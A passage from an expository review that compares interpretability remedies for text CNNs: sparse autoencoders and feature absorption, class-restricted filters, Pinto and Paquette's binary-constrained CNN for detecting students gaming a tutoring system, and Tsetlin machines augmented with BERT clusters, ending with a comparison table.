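Absorption also matters for labels. It occurs when a specialised feature takes over cases that belong to a broader one. For example, a "refund" feature might stay at zero for "refund please" because a narrower feature covers that phrase. An inactive feature therefore doesn't prove that its concept is absent.

The number of features must also be chosen, like the bandwidth in mean shift. The survey also reports a synthetic test with 128 known features, in which one type of autoencoder recovered 98.4 percent of them when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4 percent when it could use 50. For a real classifier, no one knows the right number. Data may also be scarce. Le Bail and colleagues trained on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 sentences, and the film-review dataset MR is at the bottom of that range.

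### Filters that serve only one class

All these remedies start from a trained network. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviews networks designed from the start to provide an explanation along with the prediction, so there is no separate explanation that might misrepresent the network.

A simple version for a text CNN would assign each filter to one class and penalise it for responding to texts from the others. Restricting each filter's output weights to one class isn't enough. In the earlier correction example, filter A already counts only for the positive class and B only for the negative, yet A still responds to Q. Penalising A's response to negative texts would train it to stop responding to Q.

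Filters restricted to a single class would be easier to summarise, but they could still be polysemantic. Both of the refund filter's patterns belong to complaints, and both of the Yelp filter's belong to praise, so neither filter would have to change. If the classes were dozens of topics, each would contain fewer patterns, and the restriction would separate more of them. It would also require more filters, because a phrase that helps identify two topics would need a filter for each.

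### Filters that have to match exactly

In *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, Pinto and Paquette (2025) forced each filter of a CNN to become a readable pattern. The CNN detects students who "game the system" in a mathematics program by guessing or by collecting hints until the answer appears. Its input is a sequence of five student actions rather than text, and each action is described by yes-or-no features such as "asked for help" or "gave a similar answer". A filter covers three actions, much as a text filter covers three words.

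They added four penalties to the usual training loss. One pushes every weight toward 0 or 1:

$$L_{\text{bin}} = \sum_{w} |w^2 - w|$$

One penalty is zero for a weight of 0 or 1, and 0.25 for a weight of 0.5. The other penalties discourage filters that require too many features per action, more than one type of submission at once, or combinations that can't occur. Each filter becomes a checklist in which a 1 means the feature must be present and a 0 means it doesn't matter.

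The output layer has no learned weights. It divides a filter's score by the number of ones in the filter, so a perfect match gives 1. A steep function then turns any lower score into almost zero. A filter with 12 ones that matches 11 of them gets 0.92, which counts as no match. One perfect match from any filter is enough to flag the student.

The refund filter mixes patterns because its threshold is well below its highest possible score, which makes it act as an "or". Here, each filter's threshold equals its highest possible score, so every filter acts as an "and" and alternative patterns need separate filters.

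The constraints eventually stopped the network from learning, so Pinto and Paquette kept restarting it, for 50 rounds with 2,048 filters each. Of the resulting 102,400 filters, 25,981 were precise enough to keep, but only 1,359 of those were distinct. They then removed filters that a more general one made redundant, which left 210, and the final model used 132.

The model's agreement with a human expert's labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.319 on the test data, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Thirteen patterns that researchers had written with an expert's help scored 0.330, and an earlier machine-learning model built on the expert's features scored 0.376. Pinto and Paquette tested only on sequences of exactly five actions, so the comparison may not be exact. They argue that the model didn't overfit, but it seems to have done so to some extent, since its kappa on the training data was 0.541.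 They don't report results for the same CNN without constraints, so the constraints' effect on accuracy is unknown.

The filters are the only learned part of the model, so an explanation based on them leaves nothing out. It is less clear whether people find them readable. They require 12 features on average, compared with about five for the expert's patterns, and no one has tested them with teachers or students.

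Applying this design to text would prevent filters from giving similar words similar scores. The entries of a word vector have no meaning that a yes-or-no checklist could use, so the input would have to be the words themselves.

### Rules made of words

Tsetlin machines learn rules about words instead of filters. Each rule, called a clause, joins conditions with "and", each requiring a word to be present or absent, such as "basketball and winning and team and olympic". Each clause has a counter for every possible word. The counter moves up or down during training and determines whether the clause includes the word. Clauses vote for or against a class. A clause can't represent two alternative patterns the way a filter can, because all its conditions must hold.

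A clause can also require words that appear anywhere in a review, not just within one window. It could require "can't", "go" and "wrong", and so include the negation that the Yelp filter misses. But unlike a filter's output, a clause doesn't depend on word order.

Basic Tsetlin machines treat all words as unrelated. Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Clusters are All You Need*, tried to add knowledge of meaning. They divided news articles into 200 clusters with the help of BERT, and trained a Tsetlin machine to find typical words for each cluster. For a new classification task, they assigned each text to a cluster, added that cluster's words to the text, and trained a second Tsetlin machine on the result. The table shows accuracy in percent on three of their five datasets.

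| Model | AG News, 4 topics | DBpedia, 14 categories | Reuters R52, 52 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character-level CNN | 87.2 | 98.3 | 85.4 |
| Basic Tsetlin machine | 88.3 | 98.2 | 84.6 |
| Tsetlin machine with words from BERT-large clusters | 94.8 | 99.1 | 95.3 |
| BERT-large | 95.7 | 99.4 | 94.3 |

The added words bring accuracy close to BERT's, and above it on Reuters. But Gao and colleagues seem to have chosen 200 clusters because that number gave the best accuracy in these same results, which favors their method. They took the BERT results for AG News and DBpedia from an earlier study, so the training data may differ. They also report the same margin of ±0.64 points for all five datasets, which is hard to explain if they measured each one separately.

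The added words also weaken the claim that the model is interpretable. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a sentence about a soccer team gets the extra words "basketball", "winning" and "olympic". A clause can then match "basketball" even though the original text doesn't contain the word. The clause is easy to read, but it matched because of BERT's clustering, which isn't easy to read. The basic machine doesn't have this problem, but it did about as well as the character-level CNN. Gao and colleagues show readability with examples and didn't test it on readers.

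### Weighing the remedies

The accuracy figures come from different tasks and aren't comparable across rows.

| Remedy | Accuracy | Size | Faithfulness to the original network | Evidence of readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual neurons (Dreyer and colleagues) | Unchanged | Same network plus clusters | Exact | CLIP similarity, on images |
| Splitting (Hesse and colleagues) | Unchanged if the network adds the copies before pooling | Three channels for each one split | Exact, but lost with separate pooling | Activations and example images |
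| Sparse autoencoder (Le Bail and colleagues; Kerrigan and colleagues) | Not the main aim | 20 concepts, or 6,144 features for 768 activations | 89 to 98 percent of predictions kept | Automatic similarity; five testers with mixed views |
| Constrained CNN (Pinto and Paquette) | Kappa 0.319, against 0.330 for expert patterns | 132 filters | Not applicable, as it is a new model | No human test |
| Tsetlin machine (Gao and colleagues) | 94.8 percent on AG News, against 95.7 for BERT-large | 2,000 clauses, plus BERT to assign clusters | Not applicable, as it is a new model | Worked examples |

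Someone who wants to explain an existing text CNN can rule out the last two rows, because explaining a new model's predictions doesn't explain the existing model's. A split with separate pooling is also risky for them unless they check how many predictions change.

None of these studies tests whether separating a filter's patterns helps a person more than a good description of the original filter would. Pinto and Paquette propose a suitable test, in which people predict a model's output from an explanation. For a text filter, one could show readers new phrases and ask which ones will pass the threshold. One group would see the separated units, each with a label, and the other would see the original filter with a list of its patterns. If both groups did equally well, separation would be worth the effort only for someone who wants to change the classifier.
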